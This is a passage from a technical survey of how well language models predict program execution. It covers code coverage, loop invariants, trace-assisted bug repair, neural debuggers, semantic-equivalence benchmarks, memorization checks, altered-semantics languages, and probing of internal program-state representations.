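| Instruction-pointer network with error node | 68.7% | 73.8% |

The last two networks used the description at every step, while the others received it as a comment at the top of the program. When all five received it as a comment, the network with the error node scored 71.6%, only 3.3 points above the best of the other designs.

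About half of the test programs ran without an error, compared with 93.4% of all the programs collected. A tool that wrongly flagged 10% of the working programs in the full collection would raise more false alarms than there are programs with errors.

### Which lines run, and what is always true

Code coverage records which lines a test executes. Developers use it to find code their tests never reach, and some safety standards for aircraft and car software require it. In *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution*, Tufano, Chandel and colleagues (2023) gave language models a Python function and a test, and asked them to mark each line as executed or missed.

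GPT-4 did best. With several worked examples in its prompt, it marked 90.5% of lines correctly, but it got every line right for only 30.0% of the tests, or 24.5% according to the paper's conclusion. The line score is high partly because most lines execute. Judging from the size of the dataset, marking every line as executed would probably get about 80% of lines right, but it would never get a whole test right because the dataset excludes tests that execute every line.

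Tufano and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was right on 22.5% of the lines connected with branches, and conclude that it reasons poorly about conditions. That number is hard to interpret, because a line either executes or does not, so random answers should be right about half the time.

Models have since improved. In tests by Hasanov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 listed the executed lines correctly for most CRUXEval functions, but much less often for programs with more complicated control flow. Tufano and colleagues built coverage prediction into two tools in 2023. One highlights the lines it predicts a developer's tests will reach, and the other requests more tests when predicted coverage is too low. The second tool cannot guarantee coverage, although they say it does, because the model still makes mistakes.

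A loop invariant is a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop. In the 2014 program that starts with `j=8584` and repeatedly adds 920, `j` equals 8584 + 920*k* after *k* passes. This invariant proves that `j` is 15944 after eight passes. The condition "`j` is at least 8584" is also an invariant, but it is too weak to prove this. *Quokka* (2025) likewise notes that correct invariants are easy to find, but ones strong enough to help with a proof are hard to find.

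Traditional tools often find a program's invariants by running it several times and reporting the conditions that held in every run. *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to predict invariants from the source code alone. The models did best when they worked through the program in order, writing the invariants in a scratchpad. Their invariants were about as good as those a traditional tool found from five runs.

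Five runs are a weak test, since a condition can hold in all of them by coincidence. *Quokka* criticizes earlier work for treating the output of Daikon, a tool of this kind, as the correct answer. Daikon's invariants can be wrong, and a model can lose credit for writing `a >= 1` where Daikon has `a > 0`, which is equivalent for whole numbers. Checking each proposed invariant with a program verifier is better, because a wrong prediction then wastes some time but cannot lead to a false proof.

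### Real traces in the prompt

Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, went back to running the code, but had a language model interpret the trace. Their format writes the values into the program as comments, numbered in the order they occurred. This shortened example is a function that should return the odd numbers first:

```
def separate(lst):        # (0) lst=[1, 2, 3]
    odd = []              # (1) odd=[]
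    even = []             # (2) even=[]
    for n in lst:         # (3) n=1; (5) n=2; (7) n=3
        if n % 2:
            even.append(n)  # (4) even=[1]; (8) even=[1, 3]
        else:
            odd.append(n)   # (6) odd=[2]
    return odd, even      # (9) return ([2], [1, 3])
```

The mistake is visible at step 4, where 1 goes into the list of even numbers. For long loops, the trace shows only the first few values and the last one. With this format, 95% of the test problems fit into 2,000 tokens, compared with 60% for the line-by-line traces of Nye and colleagues.

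Ni and colleagues then trained Google's PaLM 2-L on its own successful repairs. For each difficult problem, the model wrote 32 explanations of the bug, each with a corrected program. The researchers kept those whose program passed the tests, trained the model on them, and repeated the process up to ten times. On a set of faulty MBPP programs, the share repaired on the first attempt rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. On a second benchmark, not used in training, it rose from 32.2% to 42.5%. (The abstract reports a gain of 14.3 points there, but the results table gives 10.3.)

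Traces accounted for only about five points of this gain, since a version that never saw them, in training or testing, still improved from 19.0% to 44.1%. When the researchers withheld traces at test time, the model trained with them repaired 40.8%, less than the version that had never had them. Training on traces apparently did not teach the model to work out the missing values itself.

The explanations did not clearly raise the repair rate either, but they can help a programmer decide whether to accept a repair. Human raters judged the trained model's explanations much better than the original model's and about as good as GPT-3.5's.

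### A debugger without an interpreter

A trace-writing model such as Meta's Code World Model predicts a program's execution line by line, whereas programmers usually skip the parts of a run they trust and stop at the part they suspect. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained language models to skip ahead in the same way. The model receives the code, the current program state and a debugger command, and predicts the state in which the program would stop next.

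The following program is adapted from theirs:

```
1  def add(c, d):
2      return c + d
3  def func(a, b):
4      y = add(a, b)
5      return y
6  def main():
7      return func(1, 2)
```

Suppose that execution has reached line 4, with `a` = 1 and `b` = 2. The commands lead to different states:

| Command | What the model should predict |
|---|---|
| Step into | The start of `add`, with `c` = 1 and `d` = 2 |
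| Step over | Line 5, with `y` = 3 |
| Step return | `func` returns 3 |
| Breakpoint at line 2 | Line 2, with `c` = 1 and `d` = 2 |
| Continue | The program ends normally |

For "step into", the model always predicts the next state. "Step over" treats a function call as one step, so here the model must predict the result of `add` without writing out what happens inside it. "Step return" and "breakpoint" can skip any number of lines. For "continue", the model predicts whether the program ends normally, fails, or never stops.

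To get training data, Beck and colleagues arranged recorded traces as trees, in which the steps inside a function call hang below the line that made the call. Each command is a rule for moving through the tree. "Step over" goes to the next state on the same level, and "step into" goes down a level if there is a call. The researchers chose commands at random and recorded the state each one led to, which produced about 115 billion tokens.

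They also reversed the trees and trained the models to predict earlier states. Unlike an ordinary debugger, which can go backwards only through a recorded run, the network can start from any state. But several earlier states could often have led to the same later one. If `add` returned 3, its arguments could have been 1 and 2, or 10 and −7. The model can only predict a plausible earlier state, which may still be enough for someone looking for an input that triggers a bug.

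Beck and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model and trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. The large model predicted the exact next state more than 90% of the time for the debugger commands "step into", "step over", "step return" and "breakpoint". Most of the errors were in variable values. Both kinds of model reliably predicted which line comes next.

On CRUXEval, the models had to jump to a function's output, or back to its input, in a single prediction:

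| Model | Input, backwards | Output, step return | Output, breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 40.7% | 34.4% | 44.9% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | 53.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 77.9% | 83.2% |

The breakpoint scores are higher because the command includes the text of the return line, which shows the model where the function will end. Without that text, the large model scores 77.9%, compared with the 58.1% that Beck and colleagues cite for the original Code World Model making the same jump. When the original model writes out the full trace, it still scores about ten points higher than the large model. Accuracy fell as the models had to skip more of the run, especially for the small ones.

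An accuracy of 90% per command is low for a debugger. If errors are independent, ten commands in a row would all be right only about 35% of the time. A programmer also could not tell which values were wrong. Beck and colleagues have not yet tested whether their models help anyone find or repair a bug.

### What an edit changes

A related question is whether two versions of a program behave the same way. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from the web framework Django, where two proposed repairs print a year as two digits:

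```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

Two repairs to the same code both seem to turn the year 476 into 76. But the first calls `format`, which their file defines as a function that expects a date instead of a number, so that repair crashes. A model reasoning freely assumed that `format` was Python's usual function and judged the repairs equivalent. The model did better when the prompt required it to state what each repair does and trace each test before answering, because it then looked up the definition.

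On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, this requirement raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model needed almost three times as many steps. In a second experiment, the model compared 200 repairs written by an AI agent with the known correct ones and was right 93.0% of the time. Measuring only how similar the two texts were gave 73% accuracy. When the model was wrong, it had sometimes stopped tracing too early, guessed what an unavailable library function did from its name, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it.

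For *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five automatic edits to short MBPP programs. Some edits change what a program does, such as swapping `+` and `-`, while others preserve its behaviour, such as renaming a variable or rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop. A model has to determine whether the behaviour changed, which edit changed it, and what the full sequence of edits was.

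| Model | Behaviour changed? | Which edit? | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Mistral-Small-24B detects changes almost as well as the leading models, but often cannot identify their cause. Written reasoning made a large difference here too. Qwen3-235B identified the right edit in 93.5% of cases with written reasoning and a worked example, but in only 43.5% without them.

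These tasks only partly test reasoning about execution. A model that detects a `+` where there used to be a `-` can often answer the first two questions without working out any values. Some cases need more care, since changing `a > b` to `b < a` has no effect while changing it to `a < b` does. The third task is mostly a matter of keeping track of edits. The model has to recover even the harmless ones, and one omission makes the whole answer wrong, which helps explain why no model got more than 1.1% of the five-edit sequences right.

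### Why not just run the code?

Running a program in an interpreter usually takes little compute and always gives the exact result. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an arrangement in which the model writes a program and a real interpreter executes it and returns the result, which is how current coding agents work. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 records of agents repairing software and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task.

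One argument for predicting results instead of running the code is that setting up a project to run is often harder than running it. Each project needs the right language version and libraries, and someone has to maintain that environment. *SWE-World* (2026) therefore replaces the environment with trained models. An agent can still read and edit real files, but one model predicts what its commands would print and another predicts the final test results. Prediction is most promising when the question is narrow, as in the task on which Ugare and Chandra reported 93.0%. Even in that task, the model had a correct repair for comparison, which a programmer with a new bug does not have. On the broader questions that Taherkhani and colleagues asked about test runs in real projects, even the best model was usually wrong.

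Beck and colleagues add that a network can simulate unfinished code, which no interpreter accepts. This is true, but the evidence that the network's predictions are accurate comes from programs that run, because the researchers needed real traces to check them. Bieber and colleagues' contest programs could all run too. Code with missing parts or unknown libraries is likely to be harder, since the model has less information.

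Code can also be too slow or too dangerous to run. But slow programs tend to have long executions, for which predictions are less reliable. Dangerous code can usually be run on an isolated machine, and a program wrongly predicted to be harmless could do serious damage.

The strongest case for using a model instead of running the code concerns questions about all possible inputs. A test run covers one input, so no number of runs can prove that a loop invariant always holds or that a program always stops. A model can predict the answers to such questions, but its predictions are not proofs. Ugare and Chandra cite work in which language models predicted with competitive accuracy whether programs stop, yet often failed to give a valid proof. The predictions are most useful when a verifier can check them.

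Lin and colleagues tested how much coding agents gain from running code. They gave Claude Code and Codex 200 repair tasks under two conditions. In one, the agents could run code without limit. In the other, they were told not to run the project's code and didn't have the libraries it needs, though they could still use Python for simple commands. Forbidding execution lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.25 percentage points, or five out of 400 attempts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long without execution.

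This weakens the objection, because exact results helped little on these tasks. It also weakens the case for neural debuggers, because predicted test results are unlikely to help an agent more than real ones do. The experiment does not show that the agents predicted execution correctly. A model can often repair a bug by recognizing a familiar mistake, and it may have seen some of these public tasks in training. Between 81% and 100% of the two agents' failed repairs had passed the tests that the agents chose to run. The agents had mostly failed to test the right thing, so perfect predictions of the same tests would also have misled them.

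## Whether correct outputs show that a model follows the program

A coding agent that repairs a bug without running the code may have traced the program, or it may have recognized a familiar mistake. Output prediction raises the same doubt. A model that gives the right result for many different programs seems to compute what the programs compute, because luck could not produce so many exact answers. But this inference fails if an easier method gives the same answers on the test. The following function allows several:

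```
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for ch in text:
        if ch in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

A function that counts vowels returns 3 for the input "banana". A model may recall this answer from training data, or it may read only the function's name and count the vowels without using the code. It may also have learned a partial algorithm, such as one that works for short words but fails on long ones. Zaremba and Sutskever warned about memorization in 2014, and most Neural GPUs learned a partial algorithm for addition that failed on long carries.

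These methods fail in different ways. Recall does not help with a new input. If someone deletes the "u" from `"aeiou"`, the function returns 0 for "sunburn", but a model that relies on the function's name would still answer 2. A partial algorithm may fail on a much longer input.

### New inputs and rewritten code

Spiess and colleagues created their ten new inputs for each CRUXEval function by automatically varying the original input. They also changed the code in two ways that preserve its behaviour. One replaced the names with common but unrelated ones from 50 popular Python projects. The other restructured the code, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding lines that have no effect.

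| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | New names | Restructured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9% | 62.9% | 29.7% | 61.3% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost little or no accuracy under these changes, but GPT-5.2's scores suggest that it had memorized part of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.2*, the model's knowledge extends to August 2025, more than a year and a half after CRUXEval's release. Changing the prompt also lowered GPT-5.2's score on the original functions and inputs to 76.2%, close to its scores on the altered versions. But part of that drop occurred because the new prompt mentioned exceptions (errors that stop a program), and GPT-5.2 then sometimes predicted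 one where none occurred.

GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2 on the new inputs, despite being much smaller. Spiess and colleagues suggest that storing a model's weights with less precision may make it more robust. A simpler explanation is the reasoning setting. They used each model's default settings, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives that model's default reasoning effort as "none", whereas GPT-5 Nano probably did reason. If so, GPT-5.2's scores of roughly 76% to 80% on altered items show what it can do without written reasoning, and are weak evidence of what it can do with written reasoning.

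GPT-5.2 got all ten inputs right for 56.1% of the functions. Spiess and colleagues find this worrying because they argue that a model that truly understands a program should get every input right. But if the model's errors were independent, the figure would be only about 10%. Its errors are concentrated in certain functions, and it handles many of the others reliably. Either a method that works only for some programs or a sound method that fails when a program needs too many steps for an immediate answer would produce this pattern.

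The new names had little effect on most models. This is only weak evidence that models don't guess from names in general, because CRUXEval calls every function `f`, so the original names already reveal little. Misleading text can reduce accuracy more. In one condition of *CodeCrash* (2025), which adds such text to programs, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy at predicting inputs fell by 24.8 points when it answered immediately and by 19.0 points when it reasoned first. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 17.6 and 6.0 points, respectively.

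Some of the altered inputs made the functions fail with an exception. CRUXEval's original prompt asks for an output value and does not mention exceptions, and with it GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception in only 14.8% of these cases. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about exceptions, GPT-5.2's score rose to 80.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 48.6% to 98.2%. The low scores were therefore mostly due to the original prompt's wording.

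### A language in which plus means minus

Even on a new program, a model can rely on what its symbols usually mean. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, therefore changed the language. They used a small version of C and gave 11 models its complete rules along with each program. Each rule has a condition above a line and the step it allows below:

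$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma\rangle \rightarrow v_3} \qquad\qquad \frac{v_3 = v_1 - v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma\rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

Here $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are numbers and $\sigma$ is the program state. The rule on the left is ordinary addition. Under the rule on the right, the program still contains a plus sign, but executing it subtracts. The altered language also exchanges the meanings of `*` and `/`, of `<` and `>`, and of several other pairs. A simple test item could look like this:

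```
a = 12;
b = 4;
if (a < b) { ans = a + b; } else { ans = a * b; }
```

In ordinary C, 12 is not less than 4, so the program multiplies and `ans` is 48. In the altered language, `<` means "greater than", so the condition is true. `a + b` then subtracts 4 from 12, and the correct answer is 8. A model that uses the ordinary rules outputs 48. A model that applies the new arithmetic but the old comparison divides 12 by 4 and outputs 3. One that applies the new comparison but the old arithmetic outputs 16.

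In a third version of the language, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The table shows how often a selection of the models gave the correct final values for 162 programs adapted by hand from coding problems, with a median length of 19 lines:

| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, immediate answer | 50% | 33% | 4% | 19% |
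| Qwen2.5 32B, written reasoning | 81% | 69% | 3% | 33% |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Several of the models that scored low in the fourth column did well with symbols they had hardly ever seen, so a general inability to use rules from the prompt does not explain the low scores. The symbols' familiar meanings seem to interfere with applying the rules. Most models could also match each rule with its description in ordinary language, so they could read the notation.

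The notation still made a large difference to the scores. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules in a second notation, which uses fewer, broader rules. With exchanged meanings, QwQ-32B's score rose from 7% to 71% in this notation, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A single score on this test therefore doesn't measure a fixed ability to follow changed rules.

Written reasoning more than doubled Qwen2.5 32B's score under ordinary rules but didn't help with exchanged meanings. Models trained for reasoning scored anywhere from 2% to 98% on that version, so the training was not enough by itself. On automatically generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of these models, got only 69% right under ordinary rules and 39% with exchanged meanings.

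A harder task required the complete trace, with every state and the name of every rule applied. Only four of the 11 models produced any fully correct traces. Under ordinary rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correct traces for 32% of the programs, although it had given correct final values for 99% of the same set. This gap is limited evidence of a shortcut, because a model could follow every state correctly and still fail the trace by naming one rule wrong.

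*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses the same programs but tests whether models can predict if each one runs and, if not, which rule it breaks. The errors include dividing by zero and using `break` outside a loop. On the programs adapted by hand, the median loss was 19 points with exchanged meanings and 32 with new symbols, the reverse of the earlier pattern. This is probably because exchanging operators leaves keywords such as `break` unchanged, so most of the errors look the same as before.

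Written reasoning again helped mainly with new symbols, where it raised Ministral 3 14B's score from 32% to 91%. With exchanged meanings, the score rose only from 75% to 79%.

### Right outputs and wrong intermediate states

A model that follows the language's rules should also get the same answer from two programs that do the same thing in different ways. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, collected 255 solutions to 60 coding problems, written by several language models. Each problem has about four solutions, which all pass the same tests but differ in their text. The benchmark also has 243 questions about intermediate states. One of the sample questions concerns a function like this, shown with different names:

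```
def f(nums, m):
    for k in range(len(nums)):
        if k > 0:
            nums[k] = (m * nums[k] + nums[k - 1]) % 10
    return nums
```

The input is the list `[1, 5, 9]` with `m` = 2, and the task is to find the value of `nums[1]` in the second pass. The calculation is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11, and `% 10` keeps the last digit, so the answer is 1.

Gao and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model predicted the right output for every solution on every test input. They tested eight models, including these:

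| Model | Problems solved, direct prompt | States right, direct prompt | Problems solved, step-by-step prompt | States right, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude-4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0% | 62.9% | 34.1% | 63.3% |

Gao and colleagues call it "superficial execution" when a model gets the output right but the states wrong. GPT-5 seems to be a clear case. With the direct prompt, it got 18.8% of the states right on the problems it solved, almost the same as its score on states across all problems. If its correct outputs came from following the states, it should have got more of the states right on the problems it solved.

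Oddly, though, the two models with the best outputs were among the three worst on states, and a different prompt raised o3's score from 9.7% to 67.6%. Even with the direct prompt, o3 was probably reasoning, since OpenAI lists no setting that turns its reasoning off. The direct prompt may have led both models to misread the question or answer in the wrong form.

With the step-by-step prompt, seven of the eight models answered 63% to 68% of the questions about states correctly, although they solved anywhere from 34% to 88% of the problems. The models may share a weakness, or about a third of the questions may be unclear or have a wrong expected answer. Language models wrote the questions from recorded traces and five experts checked them, but some errors could remain. CoRE shows that a correct output is poor evidence that a model can answer questions about the states correctly, but its figures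 probably overstate how often models skip the execution.

The evidence from the different solutions is also mixed. With the direct prompt, GPT-5 was right on 95.4% of single solutions but on all solutions for only 84.6% of problems. Independent errors would give about 82%, so occasional slips are enough to explain the difference. However, models generally did best on code written by models from the same company. This suggests that familiarity with a style of code helps, which would not be true of a pure interpreter.

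### Reading the program state inside a network

Researchers can also look for the program state in a network's internal vectors. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on those vectors while leaving the network itself unchanged. To find which way a robot is facing, for example, the probe computes a score for each direction $k$ from the vector $h$ and chooses the highest:

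$$\hat z = \underset{k}{\arg\max}\ (w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$. If the probe gives the right direction for new programs, the vector contains information about the direction.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) applied this method to a 350-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on programs in Karel, the robot language from the synthesis experiments. Each training text had five pairs of input and output grids, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that turns each input into its output. The programs used only five different instructions and had no loops or if-statements. The transformer learned only to predict the next token, and the texts contained no intermediate states. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

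As the transformer generated each instruction, Jin and Rinard used probes to read the robot's position and direction and whether it faced an obstacle. In the first half of training, the transformer often generated the same few programs regardless of the grids. It then learned to generate varied programs, though most were still wrong. In the last quarter of training, its success rate rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probes' accuracy rose with it.

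A probe can succeed even if the transformer doesn't track the robot, because the vectors might contain only the starting grid and the instructions, and the probe might learn to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions and trained new probes on the same vectors. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Normally the robot ends one step to the east. If left and right swap meanings, it ends one step to the west. If the vectors contain only the starting grid and the instructions, a probe should learn either version equally well.

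| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes did best with the original meanings, so the vectors contain more than a list of instructions. Exchanging left and right had a small effect, probably because the new route is mostly a mirror image of the old one, and a probe can learn to convert between them. The differences were also smaller for the strongest probe, which can interpret more of the instructions itself. Without such a control, a high score may therefore reflect the probe's own computation rather than what the vectors contain.

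Jin and Rinard also found weaker evidence that the transformer represents states it has not reached yet. The strongest probe was 77.3% accurate two instructions ahead, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. That assumption was more accurate than the probe one instruction ahead.

The experiment shows that next-token training can produce a partial record of program states, at least for very simple programs. It does not show that the transformer uses the record to choose its next instruction. Both the probes and the programs improved in the second half of training, but one improvement may not have caused the other.

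### How transformers track rearrangements

Researchers can find out which vectors a network uses by replacing some of them and checking whether its answer changes, a method called activation patching. Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas combined it with probes in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 successive rearrangements. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text.

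A model could in theory follow the sequence one rearrangement at a time, but it would then need about 100 layers for the last one. The shortcut of Liu, Ash and colleagues, which combines neighbouring rearrangements, needs only seven. Let $P_l(t)$ stand for the combined rearrangement that the model has worked out at position $t$ after layer $l$. Each layer joins two results from the layer before:

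$$P_l(t) = P_{l-1}\left(t - 2^{l-1}\right) \cdot P_{l-1}(t)$$

The product of two groups of rearrangements means doing the first group and then the second. In the first layer, position 8 combines rearrangements 7 and 8. In the second, it adds 5 and 6, which position 6 has already combined, and in the third, it adds 1 to 4 from position 4. Li, Guo and Andreas call this method the associative algorithm.

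Some models learned a variant that first computes parity. Swapping two objects is an odd rearrangement, and rotating three objects is even because it takes two swaps. The final order is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd rearrangements, and a few layers are enough to count them. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects, and the model then chooses among these by combining rearrangements as before. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach in a proof, where each block of layers tracks one part of the state and the next block builds on the result.

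To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers took two sequences that differ only in their first rearrangement. They ran the model on one sequence and replaced its vectors for the first few positions, at one layer, with those from the other. In the early layers, the original vectors are needed for only a short stretch at the start. With each further layer, the information about the first rearrangement moves further along the sequence, and the stretch that no longer matters roughly doubles, as the associative algorithm predicts. The probe results also fit this algorithm. In models that used the variant, a linear probe could also read the parity in the early layers.

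Both kinds of model can be accurate at the length used in training, so their outputs at that length don't show which algorithm they have learned. On longer sequences, accuracy fell steeply for both, though the models without the parity step generally stayed accurate up to greater lengths. The models with the parity step often still got parity right after they had started getting the full order wrong.

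Small differences in training determined which algorithm a model learned. For some models, changing only the order of the training examples changed the algorithm. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, but training them first to predict parity led them to learn the variant instead.

The researchers found no evidence that any model followed the rearrangements one by one. They warn that their measurements are consistent with the two algorithms but don't prove that the models use exactly these, and they leave open whether language models track state this way in code or ordinary text. Their experiments, like Jin and Rinard's, examine what a network computes in its layers, whereas a reasoning model does part of its computation in the text it writes, as Nye and colleagues' model did in its scratchpad.

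### Shortcuts and understanding

"Following a program" can mean getting the program's result on every input, or going through the same states on the way. A model that combines rearrangements in pairs can get every result right without going through the program's states, and so can a network that learns a shortcut for a loop. Optimizing compilers also replace some loops with a single multiplication, and the compiled program is still correct.

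Programmers who read a loop that adds 920 eight hundred times will take a shortcut too and multiply, which normally shows that they understand the loop. But they can usually also give the value after the fourth pass. Jin and Rinard cite research on beginners that links the ability to trace code with the ability to explain it. Questions about intermediate states are therefore a fair test of a model meant to help with debugging, even if it can produce correct outputs without working out those states.

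A model that knows what programs mean might also fail when `+` means subtraction. Reading `+` as addition is part of knowing C, and a person who had to subtract instead would probably make occasional mistakes. The Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 95% of the programs right under ordinary rules and 77% with new symbols, so a complete lack of semantic knowledge can't explain why it got only 3% right with exchanged meanings.

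Still, 3% is far worse than occasional slips would produce, and the problem can arise in ordinary code. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of a Python class `X` that defines `+` as subtraction, so that `X(10) + X(3)` contains 7. Python's own rules require this answer, so a model that always adds would get it wrong.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of text cannot learn its meaning. According to Jin and Rinard, Bender and Koller allow an exception for programs paired with tests, if the developer has built in the ability to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's transformer had no such ability built in, yet it learned something about what the instructions do. But its training texts included the results of running programs, so the experiment does not settle what a model could learn from source code alone. Jin and Rinard also cite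 a proof that, under strong assumptions, text alone is not enough to learn the semantics of some programs.

Success on altered tests is also limited evidence that a model follows the program. Gemini 3 Pro's 97.2% on all ten new inputs makes recall very unlikely, but the functions are short and the inputs were small variations on the originals, so a partial algorithm could pass such a test and fail on longer runs. Cai and colleagues proved that their network adds numbers of any length, but nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that reads arbitrary Python programs.
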